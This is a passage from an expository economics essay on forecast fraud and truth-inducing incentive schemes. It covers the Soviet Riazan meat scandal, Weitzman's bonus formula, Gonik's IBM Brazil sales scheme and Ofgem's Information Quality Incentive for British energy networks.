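|---|---|
| Riazan's own production | about 60,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought elsewhere, including in Moscow's shops | 39,500 |
| Cattle officially counted but left on farms to fatten | 31,200 |
| Meat sold back to farms and counted again, with false receipts | 16,800 |

The law allowed the purchases, but they added nothing to the country's supply. Some of the cattle left to fatten were real, but officials had counted others twice or made them up. Gorlizki thinks the last figure is probably too low. The campaign left the region's collective farms with debts of almost 350 million roubles.

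Other regions followed Riazan's example. Tula and Kostroma also pledged three times their plans, and Gorky 2.6 times. These pledges made the fraud harder to hide, because one region could buy meat from its neighbours but the regions could not all do so at once. Larionov promised 200,000 tons for 1960. He killed himself on 22 September that year, just before his dismissal. The party expelled five leading officials in Riazan, but nobody there faced prosecution.

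An impossible target did not always lead to fraud on this scale. Kirov, a similar region, competed with Riazan for the national lead in meat. Its leader, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, bullied his subordinates at least as much as Larionov did, and in 1960 he raised the region's pledge from 130,000 tons to 180,000. Yet Kirov issued false receipts for fewer than 1,000 tons in 1959, and for no more than 895 in the first half of 1960, when the pressure was greatest.

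Gorlizki argues that officials in Kirov did not trust one another enough to lie together. Pcheliakov replaced the party leaders of 40 of his 42 districts in 1954 and 1955 alone. Larionov protected his allies. Of the 18 district leaders he relied on most in 1956, 15 were still in their posts in 1960, and the five districts with the most false receipts all had leaders who had worked with him for years. Two regions are too few to confirm the explanation, but it is consistent with the fact that false reporting required accomplices. It also implies that the loyalty and long service that help colleagues work well together can help them deceive their superiors.

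### Did managers cheat equally every year?

Western economists who relied on Soviet statistics needed to know whether such fraud distorted the figures. In 1956 Alec Nove proposed what became known as the "law of equal cheating". He saw no reason to think that managers lied more in one year than in another. Reported output would then be too high, but reported growth would be about right.

Suppose true output rises from 100 to 105, a growth rate of 5%. If managers add 5% to their reports in both years, reported output rises from 105 to 110.25, and growth is still 5%. But if they add 5% in the first year and 10% in the second, reported output rises from 105 to 115.5, and growth appears to be 10%.

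Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman (1962), in *The Data*, took a view close to Nove's. They thought Soviet figures generally overstated output, but doubted that the overstatement had grown systematically since the early Soviet years. Allen expected only small distortions, because so many people checked a factory's reports. By contrast, Gregory Grossman and later Stephen Shenfield suspected that managers lied more when their plans were harder to meet.

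The party files support the sceptics. The number of proven frauds peaked during the war, again in 1952 and most sharply in 1960, and fell to almost nothing in between. Harrison argues that the peaks reflect more fraud rather than stricter policing. If investigators had become stricter, they would have caught more small offences, and the average fraud would have been smaller. Instead, the typical loss was more than 10% larger for each additional case in a year.

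Policing may explain more of the last peak than this argument allows. After the Riazan scandal broke, Khrushchev approved a series of investigations in other regions, which could have uncovered many large frauds from 1959 and 1960. However, the Party Control Commission admitted in 1961 that it had paid too little attention to warnings about false reports in agriculture.

The files support the claim that fraud varied more strongly than the claim that difficult plans caused it. Harrison's later account says that Shenfield was on the right track, and Riazan is a clear example of an impossible target leading to lies. But Harrison found no obvious economic cause for the three waves of fraud, and he suggests that managers also copied one another. Kirov's low figures are another reason to doubt that pressure alone explains the waves.

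Nove may still have been roughly right about growth over decades. Harrison thinks small frauds were probably always common, and directors eventually had to make up the output they borrowed. Investigators also tried to have large frauds removed from the records. Annual growth figures are harder to trust. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the direction of the error became uncertain too. According to the Jamestown Foundation, most firms now had a reason to understate output to avoid tax, while some still overstated it to get loans or subsidies.

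### Inspection and punishment

The Soviet Union had plenty of inspectors. Allen lists those inside a single factory. The chief accountant had a duty to refuse orders to falsify the books, and the head of quality control could go to prison for passing bad goods. A party secretary, paid by the party, watched the director, as did a secret police officer with a network of informers. Outside the factory, the State Bank and government auditors checked its accounts.

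But Allen also observed that the inspectors gave a successful director some freedom to break the rules. Many of them had something to gain from his success. A local party leader, for example, could win promotion by reporting that the factories and farms in his area had fulfilled their plans.

In Riazan, Larionov used his connections in Moscow to stop inspections. In October 1959 a senior statistician became suspicious when the region reported about 26,000 tons of meat in under ten days, and sent two officials to investigate. Larionov demanded that Moscow recall them, and it did. When another inspector found irregularities in a district run by one of Larionov's closest allies, Larionov had the inspector fired.

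Organisers of fraud could discredit people who reported it, and they had more witnesses to call on when more people were involved. In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, a procurement official in Riazan, wrote to Khrushchev and the Party Control Commission that the paperwork was complete but the meat was missing. The local party leader called a meeting where 13 speakers attacked Evtiukhin's character, and collected more than 60 signatures from local figures who denied the claims. Evtiukhin backed down. A senior official in Moscow later said that a similar letter had seemed convincing because so many comrades had signed it.

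Honest superiors also had reasons to be lenient. *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a study of Stalin's rule, starts from the fact that a ruler often cannot tell whether an order failed because his subordinate cheated or because the order was mistaken, so he does not know whether to punish the subordinate or help him. Belova's honest director, for example, broke many of the same rules as a thief. Experienced managers were also scarce, and a superior who knew a manager's secrets could control him more easily by keeping him in his job.

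More inspectors would not necessarily have solved the problem. Markevich (2011), in *How Much Control is Enough?*, finds that to save money, Stalin at times limited the size of the inspection system and encouraged informers. He also could not fully rely on the inspectors' loyalty, which is one reason the number of separate inspection agencies grew. Inspection may also weaken people's own honesty. Harrison cites an experiment by Schulze and Frank in which monitoring deterred dishonesty but made participants less inclined to be honest for its own sake.

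The crackdown of 1946 and 1947 is the best test of whether severe punishment deterred false reporting. In June 1947 Russia's justice minister reported that the few new cases all concerned offences from before the decree. The trials may have frightened managers into honesty, or prosecutors may have stopped looking. The minister also had a reason to say that the problem was over, because he was asking to be excused from sending monthly reports. In any case, the party files show a new wave of fraud between 1947 and 1952. Harrison cites research by Grogger which found that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity. A Soviet manager could expect to escape punishment unless he was caught up in a rare campaign.

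Inspectors who did not depend on local success, and who could protect people like Evtiukhin, would probably have caught more fraud. But better inspection could have done harm if the targets had stayed the same. Harrison argues that it was better in the long run for Larionov to lie about meeting the inflated plan than to try to meet it honestly, which would have meant slaughtering even more of the region's animals. Khrushchev would have benefited from stricter checks only if he had also let Larionov lower the pledge.

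## Bonus formulas that reward an accurate and ambitious forecast

Soviet inspectors could catch some false reports, but they could not tell planners how much a factory was able to make. In 1971 the government introduced a bonus formula that paid enterprises more for choosing a higher plan, to get them to reveal their capacity. Economists call such a formula a truth-inducing scheme, because people earn the most under it by forecasting what they really expect to deliver.

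An earlier formula, from 1965, also paid enterprises more for choosing a higher plan, but the economist Ellman observed that they went on choosing easy ones (cited in Wang, *Motivational and Information Aspects of the Reward Systems*, 1993). The 1971 formula is better known, largely because Weitzman worked out why it should lead an enterprise to forecast honestly.

### The formula

The planners begin by giving the enterprise a tentative target *t* and a tentative bonus *B* for reaching it. They also announce three rates, α, β and γ. The enterprise then chooses its own forecast *f*, which becomes its plan. Each unit by which the forecast exceeds *t* adds β to the planned bonus, and each unit by which it falls below *t* takes β away. Once the enterprise has produced its actual output *y*, it earns a further α for each unit above the forecast, or loses γ for each unit below it:

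pay = *B* + β(*f* − *t*) + α(*y* − *f*) if *y* is at least *f*

pay = *B* + β(*f* − *t*) − γ(*f* − *y*) if *y* is less than *f*

The rates have to satisfy 0 < α < β < γ.

Suppose the salesperson's manager adopts the formula. He offers her a tentative bonus of $500 for a target of 85 units, and sets α at $5, β at $10 and γ at $15. Demand is again equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120 units, and she sells enough to meet it. The table shows her pay.

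| | Forecast 80 | Forecast 100 | Forecast 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells 80 | $450 | $350 | $250 |
| Sells 100 | $550 | $650 | $550 |
| Sells 120 | $650 | $750 | $850 |
| Average | $550 | $583 | $550 |

If she knows what she will sell, she earns the most by forecasting that number. If she does not know, she earns the most on average by forecasting 100. Whatever she forecasts, she earns more by selling more, so she no longer has a reason to stop at 80, as she did under the matching reward.

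### What each rate prevents

She does not forecast low, because β is higher than α. A unit earns her $10 if she forecast it and only $5 if it is above her forecast. If units above her forecast paid $12, she would want the lowest forecast her manager would accept.

The worker does not forecast more than she can deliver, because the penalty for each unit she falls short (γ, $15) is higher than the bonus for each unit she forecasts (β, $10). She therefore loses $5 on every unit she forecasts but fails to deliver. If the penalty were only $8, she would gain $2 on each of those units and have a reason to inflate her forecast.

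She keeps selling after she has reached her forecast because α is above zero. The matching reward is the same formula with β at zero, γ at *k* and α at −*k*, and the negative α is what makes her stop. (A language model scored on forecasts of its own success needs an equivalent condition, so that it always scores more by succeeding than by failing.)

The Soviet rules required α to be at least 30% lower than β, and γ at least 30% higher.

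### The odds of reaching the forecast

When the result is uncertain, the three rates determine how cautious her forecast will be. Suppose she is thinking of raising it by one unit, which adds β to her planned bonus. If she then sells enough to reach the higher forecast, she gives up the α that the unit would have earned as a surprise, so she gains β − α. If she falls short, she pays γ for one more missing unit and loses γ − β. Let *p* be the probability that she reaches the forecast. She gains on average by raising it as long as

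*p*(β − α) > (1 − *p*)(γ − β)

As the forecast rises, *p* falls, and she stops where the two sides are equal:

*p* = (γ − β) / (γ − α)

With rates of $5, $10 and $15, *p* is 50%, so she forecasts the median. If her manager raised the penalty γ to $25, *p* would be 75%. In the table's market she is certain to sell 80 units but has only a two-in-three chance of selling 100, so she would forecast 80.

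An honest forecast under this formula is therefore the level that she has a particular chance of reaching, which may differ from her average expectation. Her manager chooses that chance when he sets the rates. He can get a more cautious forecast by raising α or γ or lowering β, and a more ambitious one by doing the opposite. Doubling all three rates would leave her forecast unchanged if she cares only about her average pay.

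If she dislikes risk, she will forecast lower. In the table, a forecast of 100 earns her only $33 more on average than a forecast of 80, but her pay then ranges from $350 to $750 instead of $450 to $650. Weitzman shows that planners who do not know an enterprise's attitude to risk can conclude only that its chance of reaching the forecast is at least *p*. The forecast may still be useful, because in Chen's model a risk-averse salesperson adjusts her forecast by the same amount in good and bad markets, so a firm that knows how much she dislikes risk can correct for it.

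### When effort can make up a shortfall

So far her sales have depended only on the market, but Weitzman also considers an enterprise that can raise its output through extra effort, at a constant cost per unit. The enterprise makes up any shortfall against its forecast if that cost is lower than the penalty γ, and accepts the shortfall if the cost is higher.

The enterprise then chooses its forecast as before, but with the cost of effort in place of γ. If extra effort costs the salesperson $12 a unit, she picks a forecast that she would have a (12 − 10) / (12 − 5), or about 29%, chance of reaching without that effort. She forecasts more ambitiously than when she could do nothing about a shortfall, and she always delivers, so planners can rely on the number more.

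Each extra unit usually takes more effort than the one before. Wang describes Miller and Thornton's 1978 analysis of this case. Suppose the salesperson's effort rises as it did in the two-year example, where a bonus of $10 a unit was enough to motivate ten extra sales. Suppose also that her ordinary pace turns out to be 80, 90 or 100 units, depending on luck. The table compares a plain commission of $10 a unit with Weitzman's formula, under which she does best to forecast 100 units.

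| Sales at her ordinary pace | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final sales with a $10 commission | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| Final sales with the formula | 95 | 100 | 105 |

Below her forecast, each sale is worth $15 to her, so in a bad quarter she makes 15 extra sales instead of ten. Above her forecast, each sale is worth $5, so in a good quarter she makes five extra. Her average sales are the same, but they vary half as much, which helps a factory that has to plan around her forecast.

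The formula also gives her a reason to move orders between quarters. If she has forecast 100 and is heading for 92, she can bring eight orders forward from next quarter. This saves her $15 an order now and costs her $10 an order next quarter, when she lowers her forecast to match. If she is heading for 108, she can hold eight orders back until next quarter. She gives up $5 on each now, then includes them in her next forecast and earns $10 on each. She gains $40 either way, and the firm gains nothing. Weitzman's model covers a single period, so it leaves out this shifting of orders.

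### Accurate forecasts of modest results

Under the formula she forecasts what she intends to deliver, which may be much less than she could. Suppose her ordinary pace is 90 and her manager sets the rates at $2, $4 and $6. The rates are in the right order, so she forecasts accurately. But the fourth extra sale is the last one worth making, so she forecasts and sells 94, whereas she would have reached 100 with rates of $5, $10 and $15. Rees made a related point in a 1985 analysis that Wang discusses: putting the rates in the right order is not enough to make an enterprise's manager reveal its capacity, because β also has to reflect how the manager weighs money against effort.

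Weitzman advises basing β on the value to the economy of a unit that the enterprise promised in advance, α on the value of an unexpected extra unit, and γ on the loss from unexpectedly being one unit short. Basic materials would need a high γ, because a shortage of steel or coal disrupts one factory after another. If all three rates are proportional to these values, the enterprise chooses the forecast that is best for the economy. To also get the right amount of effort, the planners have to set the rates equal to the full values. Weitzman found no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the rates.

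The formula can also fail if the forecast determines what resources the agent receives. Suppose the salesperson would sell 100 units, but every unit she forecasts above 100 brings promotion money that raises her sales by 0.6 units. If she forecasts 120, she sells 112. Her planned bonus is $850, but she loses $120 for the eight missing units, which leaves $730. An accurate forecast of 100 would have earned her $650. Wang cites work from the late 1970s by Loeb and Magat and by Conn, which found that managers can gain by over-forecasting when planners use their forecasts to allocate capital. This limitation is serious because allocating resources is one of the main reasons for collecting forecasts.

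### When this year's result changes next year's terms

Weitzman assumed that an enterprise ignores later periods, or that its later targets do not depend on its current results. He recognised that the ratchet effect would remain in practice, but expected it to be weaker than before because the reform was supposed to fix the tentative targets and rates for five years at a time.

If the planners do revise the targets, the formula is as vulnerable as an ordinary bonus. With β at $10, the salesperson in the two-year example would forecast 95 sales and make 95, the same number as under the plain bonus. Her forecast would be accurate, but she would still hold back because each extra sale would raise her next target by half a unit.

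Wang sets out a solution that Holmström (1982) proposed in *Design of Incentive Schemes and the New Soviet Incentive Model*. Whenever the planner raises the tentative target, he also raises the tentative bonus, by β for each unit added to the target. If the salesperson sells 100 units, her tentative target rises from 85 to 92.5, and her tentative bonus rises by $75, from $500 to $575. If she forecasts 100 again next year, her planned bonus is $575 plus $75, or $650. With the old target and tentative bonus, it would have been $500 plus $150, also $650. The higher target doesn't reduce her bonus, so she has no reason to hold back.

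Holmström argues for revising targets because the planner learns only a little about what an enterprise can do from a single forecast, and learns more from its past results. The planner can use this information without discouraging effort if he compensates the enterprise for the higher target that results.

Freixas and colleagues point out that Holmström's argument assumes the planner commits himself in advance. The enterprise also has to believe that he will keep his word. Freixas and colleagues leave open whether, without that commitment, the formula gives enterprises more or less reason to hide their capacity than a plain bonus per unit does.

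### Counterplans in practice

Planners set the tentative figures in the five-year plan, which gave each enterprise a target and a bonus fund for every year. The fund grew or shrank if the enterprise adopted a different target in its annual plan. A plan that exceeded the state's figure was called a counterplan. The term was older than the formula, as workers had been pledging counterplans since 1930.

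According to Kushnirsky's *Soviet Planning*, the real bonus rules were much messier than Weitzman's formula. Kushnirsky spent almost 14 years at a research institute under Gosplan, the state planning committee, before he emigrated. From 1973, planners used fixed rates to adjust the bonus fund for the difference between the annual and five-year targets, but they applied these rates to several measures at once, including output growth, profitability, labour productivity and the share of high-quality goods. When one measure gave poor results, they tended to add another. Enterprises in the same industry could face different systems, and the rates for meeting the same target changed substantially over the years.

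Plans also changed during the year. From 1967, ministries could alter an enterprise's output plan if they coordinated the change with Gosplan. Enterprises often had to adjust because they learned what materials they would get only after the planning period had started. Such changes undermine the formula, because a director who can get his forecast lowered in November need not fear the penalty γ for promising too much. He may also pay a penalty on a number he did not choose if his superiors can raise the forecast.

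The penalties were weak. Kushnirsky reports that in 1979 planners cut bonus funds by 128 million roubles because enterprises had missed deliveries, but this had little effect on the total delivered. The plans had been corrected so many times that officials struggled to identify the real violations. Managers could also make up what they lost through about 30 special bonus funds.

It is unclear how many managers used the freedom to choose their own targets. According to Wang, Conn observed in 1979 that they mostly kept the planners' tentative figure. A manager might fear that lowering the figure would damage his career, and raising it meant more work and risk. The planners might also have set the figure high to begin with, expecting him to raise it.

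Pevneva's *Counter planning at enterprises of Chelyabinsk region* describes how factories there tried to carry out counterplans in the 1970s through new technology and "socialist competition", official campaigns in which workplaces competed to exceed their plans. Factories in these campaigns may have set high counterplans more because of political pressure than because of the bonus formula.

Planners did not act as if enterprises now revealed their capacity. In the late 1960s Gosplan had begun looking for a way to calculate whether an enterprise's plan was demanding enough, which Kushnirsky sees as an admission that enterprises would not set themselves high targets. Gosplan continued this work after the reform and issued instructions for the calculation in 1980, by which time the government had changed the basis of the bonus fund again. Grigoriadis, in university lecture notes on socialist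 economies, also writes that managers had no incentive to reveal their real capacity.

Most of the evidence is descriptive and comes from economists and one former insider, and the effect of the formula is hard to separate from other changes in the 1970s. In 1976 Weitzman had only scattered reports, some about enterprises that had trouble understanding the procedure. The Soviet experience is a poor test of his model because planners never gave managers the stable rates and targets it assumes. It is still good evidence that a government may be unable to keep such terms stable, even when the rules require it.

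### Gonik's scheme at IBM Brazil

A company may find it easier to keep its promises to a sales force than a state does to thousands of factories. In a 1978 *Harvard Business Review* article, Gonik described a scheme with the same structure, which he had introduced for IBM's salespeople in Brazil. According to Chen, Gonik thought managers wanted a pay plan to pay people for the amount they sold, reward effort even in difficult territories, and provide good information about the market for planning.

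Under Gonik's scheme, the company sets a quota for each territory and the salesperson submits a forecast. Her bonus depends on her forecast and her sales, both measured as a share of the quota. If her quota is 80 units and she forecasts and sells 100, she reaches 125% of it. A colleague in a poor territory with a quota of 40 earns the same bonus by forecasting and selling 50. As in the Soviet formula, sales above the forecast still add to her bonus, but less than if she had forecast them, and a shortfall reduces her bonus by more than the forecast added to it.

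The company still sets the quotas. If it bases them on each person's past sales, its salespeople have the same reason to hold back as those at the Chilean drinks company.

Gonik's scheme became a standard example in business schools, but there is little evidence that it worked. Chen reports that it succeeded in Brazil "according to Gonik", who designed it, and cites no independent evaluation. Sales and forecasts could also have improved for reasons other than the scheme.

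### Choosing from a menu of pay plans

A firm can also learn what a salesperson knows by offering her several pay plans and seeing which one she chooses, without asking her for a forecast. Economists call such a set of plans a menu of contracts. Suppose the manager offers two plans, each with a salary and a fixed commission on every unit sold.

| | Expects to sell 80 | Expects to sell 120 |
|---|---|---|
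| $800 salary plus $2 a unit | $960 | $1,040 |
| $300 salary plus $7 a unit | $860 | $1,140 |

She chooses the safe salary if she expects a weak market and the higher commission if she expects a strong one. If she chooses the higher commission, her manager can tell the factory to make more. She has no forecast to hit, so she has no reason to stop selling at a particular number or to rush orders in to reach it.

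Chen compared the menu approach with Gonik's scheme in a model with two possible markets. Both reveal which market the salesperson faces, so they help the factory equally. Under Gonik's scheme, her effort depends only on the rate for forecast sales, so she works equally hard in both markets. With a menu, the firm can offer a higher commission to a salesperson who expects a strong market, which makes her work harder. But the firm must set the other plan's commission low enough that she won't choose it, so a salesperson in a weak market works less.

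In Chen's 81 numerical examples, the firm's profit under Gonik's scheme was on average 4.27% lower than under the best menu. A single pay plan for everyone, which reveals nothing about the market, earned 3.97% less than Gonik's scheme. Even the menu earned 8.82% less than the firm could have made if it could observe both the market and the salesperson's effort.

These percentages are a poor guide to what a real company would gain because, as Chen notes, changing the firm's operating costs can make them as large or as small as one likes. The comparison also favours the menu because it covers only one territory with two possible markets. With ten territories and three possible markets in each, the menu would require the firm to set 60 salaries and commission rates in total, while Gonik's scheme would need ten quotas and one formula. A firm with many territories might reasonably accept a slightly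 lower profit for a scheme it can explain to its staff.

### Experiments with truth-inducing pay

Laboratory experiments provide the clearest evidence that these formulas change what people forecast. In 1988 Chow et al. had participants perform a production task and help set their own budgets. Some worked under a truth-inducing scheme and others under one that encouraged slack. The researchers also varied whether participants knew more than their superiors about how much they could produce.

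The truth-inducing scheme led participants to build significantly less slack into their budgets when they had private information, but it made no significant difference when their superiors knew as much as they did. The theory predicts this, because a superior who already knows what someone can do does not need a formula to find out. The result suggests that firms should try such a formula first in jobs that managers understand least.

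The effect can be large. In the experiment that Hobson and colleagues analysed, students hardly padded their budgets when their pay rewarded accuracy.

Attitudes to risk limit the benefit, as Weitzman's model implies. Waller (1988), in *Slack in participative budgeting*, found that a truth-inducing scheme reduced slack among risk-neutral participants but not among risk-averse ones. A manager who introduces the formula may get honest forecasts from some staff and cautious ones from others, and may not be able to tell them apart.

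In 1991 Chow, Cooper and Haddad extended this line of research to several periods, in which a good result can also raise later targets. This is closer to real work, but participants in an experiment can still trust the experimenter to pay by the announced rules, an assurance Soviet managers did not have.

Field evidence is much scarcer. In 2010 Anderson, Dekker and Sedatole published a study of an American retailer that introduced a bonus plan and let store managers help set their sales goals. The goals became lower but predicted sales more accurately. Part of the improvement came from new information in the goals, and part from managers who met their goals without beating them. The study examined participative goals in general, not Weitzman's formula, but it suggests that some of the accuracy came from managers steering their results toward the goals.

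Weitzman also suggested using the formula in contracts where a government pays a firm's costs. If the United States hired a company to build an experimental nuclear reactor, mainly to learn what such reactors cost, it would want an honest estimate as early as possible. But the company would have a reason to misstate its costs if it had to bear part of any overrun and could keep only a smaller part of any saving. Under a version of the formula that uses costs instead of output, the company would do best to give its real estimate at the start. Britain's energy regulator later applied a similar idea to the spending forecasts of the companies it regulates.

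## A field test of a forecast-accuracy bonus in British energy regulation

The companies that own Britain's gas pipes and power lines are monopolies, so the energy regulator, Ofgem, limits what they can charge. Every few years each company submits a business plan with a forecast of what it will need to spend. Ofgem makes its own estimate, the baseline, and sets an allowance. A company that spends less than its allowance keeps part of the difference, and customers get the rest. The company and its customers share any overspending in the same way.

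This gives the company a reason both to save money and to forecast high. If it expects to spend £100 million and persuades Ofgem to allow £110 million, it gains £5 million at a sharing rate of 50% without saving anything. From the mid-2000s Ofgem tried to prevent this with the Information Quality Incentive, which applies the principle of Weitzman's formula to costs instead of output. Ofgem last used it in RIIO-1, a round of eight-year settlements that began in 2013 for most networks and in 2015 for local electricity networks.

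### What an inflated forecast cost

A company's forecast affected its income in three ways, as the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) explained in *British Gas Trading Limited*, a 2015 ruling on an appeal against Ofgem. The allowance was a weighted average of Ofgem's baseline (75%) and the company's forecast (25%), so a higher forecast raised the allowance. But a higher forecast also lowered the share of any underspending that the company kept, and it reduced an upfront payment, which could become a penalty.

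Ofgem's 2018 workshop slides, *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions*, include the payment matrix for the transmission companies, which run the long-distance networks. Suppose the baseline is £100 million and the company then spends exactly that.

| | Forecasts £100m | Forecasts £120m | Forecasts £140m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance | £100m | £105m | £110m |
| Share of underspending it keeps | 50% | 45% | 40% |
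| Underspending it keeps | £0 | £2.25m | £4.00m |
| Upfront payment | £2.50m | –£0.25m | –£3.50m |
| Total | £2.50m | £2.00m | £0.50m |

The honest forecast pays best, but not by much. Forecasting 20% too high costs the company £500,000, or half of 1% of what it spends. With a baseline of £100 million, a forecast of *f* and spending of *y*, both in millions of pounds, the company loses

(*f* − *y*)² / 800

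compared with an accurate forecast. Doubling the error makes it four times as expensive, but small errors cost almost nothing. A forecast of £105 million would cost the company about £30,000.

Unlike a reward for matching the forecast, the scheme always pays a company more for spending less. A company that forecasts £100 million and spends £90 million earns £7.5 million.

Penalties for forecasting too high were small in other sectors too. Under the matrix for gas distribution, a company that spent £85 million earned £12.4 million if it had forecast accurately and £12.1 million if it had forecast £105 million. Ofgem tested stronger versions, but even under those, a company that forecast 15% too high would have lost only the equivalent of about 1% of its spending.

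### Forecasts and expected costs

In 2018 Ofgem charted how far the companies' forecasts for RIIO-1 exceeded their costs. Ofgem had accepted some companies' plans early, which is known as fast-tracking, and had put the others through a longer review.

| Sector | All companies | Accepted early | Longer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas distribution | 22% | none | 22% |
| Electricity transmission | 20% | 14% | 23% |
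| Local electricity distribution | 10% | 1% | 14% |
| Gas transmission | 3% | none | 3% |

The costs in this comparison are what the companies expected, in their 2016/17 reports, to spend over the whole period. Local electricity networks were then only in the second year of their eight-year period, so the comparison for them is mostly between an old forecast and a newer one.

The gaps also overstate how much the companies gained, because Ofgem had already cut most of the forecasts. The local electricity companies that went through the longer review received about 7% less than they requested in their revised plans. If their forecasts were 14% above their costs, they would have spent roughly 6% less than their allowances.

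The striking difference between early and late companies does not show that early acceptance made forecasts honest, because Ofgem chose the early companies for having plans it liked. Those companies also had more to gain from a good plan, since a local electricity company accepted early received 2.5% of its spending as an upfront reward and kept 70% of any underspending. All four local electricity networks accepted early belonged to one company, Western Power Distribution.

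Western Power Distribution had forecast its own costs accurately, but they were relatively high by Ofgem's standard. After the other companies revised their plans, it ranked fifth of the six ownership groups on cost, according to the CMA.

### How a forecast could raise the baseline

Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) explains why the regulator thought the scheme had failed. The scheme rewarded honesty only if companies could not influence Ofgem's baseline estimate, but that estimate depended partly on what companies told Ofgem. A company that expected to influence the estimate could gain more from a larger allowance than it lost by forecasting inaccurately.

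A company would not have needed much influence over the baseline to profit from exaggerating. Suppose the company in the table forecasts £120 million and so persuades Ofgem to raise the baseline from £100 million to £101 million. Its allowance rises to £105.75 million. Its forecast is now only 19% above the baseline, so its other terms improve slightly. If it spends £100 million, it earns £2.53 million, compared with £2.50 million for an honest forecast. The exaggeration pays even though Ofgem has accepted only a twentieth of it. For a forecast of £140 million to pay, the baseline would have to rise by a little under £4 million.

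If a tenth of any exaggeration ended up in the baseline, the company would earn the most, £3.07 million, by forecasting about £122 million. Stronger penalties would reduce the incentive to exaggerate but not remove it. Under a strengthened matrix that Ofgem considered, forecasting £120 million would cost the company £2 million instead of £500,000, but a rise of nearly £4 million in the baseline would offset the loss.

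The matrix failed because it did not cancel the effect of a higher baseline. Weitzman's formula would fail in the same way if an enterprise could lower its tentative target by submitting a low forecast. The rule that gave the company's forecast a 25% weight in the allowance did not cause the failure, because Ofgem had set the upfront payments to cancel that rule's effect and could have produced exactly the same matrix without it.

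Some evidence suggests that forecasts moved the baseline. In local electricity, Ofgem compared the companies' plans to estimate what an efficient company would spend. After it sent most of the plans back, the companies cut them by a total of £743 million. They told the CMA that this led Ofgem to lower its estimate of efficient costs by £625 million, or 84 pence for each pound they cut. They offered this as proof that the process had helped customers, but it also suggests that high forecasts would have kept the estimate high.

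The figure is for all the companies moving together. One company acting alone would have had less influence, but it could still have had enough, since a twentieth was sufficient in the transmission example.

Ofgem gave two further reasons for high forecasts. Companies may be willing to give up some profit to avoid the risk of overspending. The scheme was also complicated, and Ofgem had seen no evidence that companies changed their internal pay to match it. An engineer who estimates the cost of replacing cables may still want a generous budget, even if her employer would earn more from an accurate forecast.

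### Padding or real savings

The companies might instead have forecast honestly and then found cheaper ways to work. If a company expects to spend £120 million, develops a better method of replacing pipes and spends £100 million, its record looks the same as if it had padded its forecast. Ofgem lets companies keep part of their savings to encourage such improvements, and it accepted that real efficiencies could explain part of the gap. Most companies argued that Ofgem had ignored specific reasons why their costs were lower than forecast.

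The best evidence of padding would be the companies' internal budgets from when they submitted their plans. If managers were already planning to spend £100 million when they asked for £120 million, the forecast was padded. The timing of the savings could also help, because new working methods usually take time to spread, whereas a padded forecast should leave money unspent from the first year. Ofgem would also need to separate out savings that came from lower material prices or from work the company postponed or no longer had to do.

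Later forecasts also help test whether companies were honestly surprised by their savings, because a company that has found a cheaper method should include it in its next plan. Ofgem (2018) reported that companies had forecast their costs too high over successive rounds, although they would have earned more by being accurate. Flyvbjerg argues that honest forecasters learn from repeated errors, which makes honest surprise less convincing as a full explanation but does not rule it out.

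Western Power Distribution expected to spend almost exactly what it had forecast. A general fall in prices would probably have lowered its costs too, so industry-wide luck is a somewhat less likely explanation for the 14% gap at the other local electricity companies. But those companies may have found more savings than Western Power Distribution did.

If companies pad their forecasts more when they have more influence over the baseline, forecasts should be most inflated where Ofgem has the fewest other sources of information. Gas transmission does not fit this pattern. Its only company's forecast was just 3% too high, even though Ofgem had no direct British competitor to compare it with. But a single company is weak evidence either way. A better test would compare types of spending within each company, to see whether forecasts were more inflated where Ofgem relied more on the company's own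 figures.

Padding probably explains some of the gap, though the published figures do not show how much. Companies had a reason to pad, the penalties were small and the errors kept recurring. Whatever the cause, the figures show that the scheme failed to produce forecasts Ofgem could accept without question.

### A change of terms after the plans were in

Ofgem also changed the terms of the local electricity scheme after the companies had submitted their plans. It had said that a company would break even if its forecast matched the baseline and it then spent that amount. But Ofgem later reduced its cost estimates to allow for savings from smart-grid technology and for changes in the prices of labour and materials. After these reductions, no company in the longer review would have earned an upfront reward.

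Ofgem therefore relaxed the terms so that a company could forecast 2.9% above the baseline and still break even. This cut the companies' combined net penalties from about £290 million to £3 million. British Gas, which supplies energy to households, appealed. It argued that the change could not improve plans that companies had already written, and would teach them to expect leniency next time. Ofgem replied that companies would also lose trust in the scheme if the regulator lowered its cost estimates and then rewarded nobody.

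The CMA accepted that Ofgem could adjust the terms, but found that Ofgem had been more generous than its own reasoning justified, and increased the net penalties by £78 million. An accurate forecast still earned a company the best payment, because Ofgem's adjustment improved every company's payment by the same proportion of its baseline, whatever it had forecast. But companies preparing their next forecasts now had to guess whether Ofgem would keep to its terms, much as Soviet managers had to guess whether planners would change theirs.

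### What replaced the scheme

By 2018 Ofgem wanted a different approach. In a consultation that March, quoted by Utility Week, the regulator said it was "very hard to conclude that the IQI was effective in its primary purpose". Ten network companies wanted to keep the scheme, and two preferred a fixed sharing rate. Supporters suggested simplifying it, strengthening the rewards and publishing the matrix before companies wrote their plans. Cadent, the largest gas distributor, also asked for a stronger version in its response, *Renewing the RIIO Framework*.

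Electricity North West argued that the weaknesses of earlier settlements were not evident in local electricity, particularly among companies that had gone through the longer review. This is hard to reconcile with Ofgem's chart, which put those companies' forecasts 14% above their expected costs. However, Electricity North West's own forecast was closer to Ofgem's baseline than any other group's.

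Ofgem considered copying the water regulator, Ofwat, which gave companies better terms for forecasting lower spending. Suppose Ofwat's baseline is £100 million. If a company forecasts £110 million, it keeps 40% of any underspending and bears 60% of any overspending. If it forecasts £80 million, it keeps 65% and bears 50%.

This encourages ambitious forecasts more than honest ones. A company that spends £90 million earns £6.5 million if it forecast £80 million, but only £6 million if it accurately forecast £90 million. If it spends £110 million, it loses £5 million after forecasting £80 million and £6 million after forecasting accurately. Whatever it expects to spend, it does at least as well with the lower forecast. The company may still avoid a low forecast for fear that Ofwat will use it to reduce the company's allowance.

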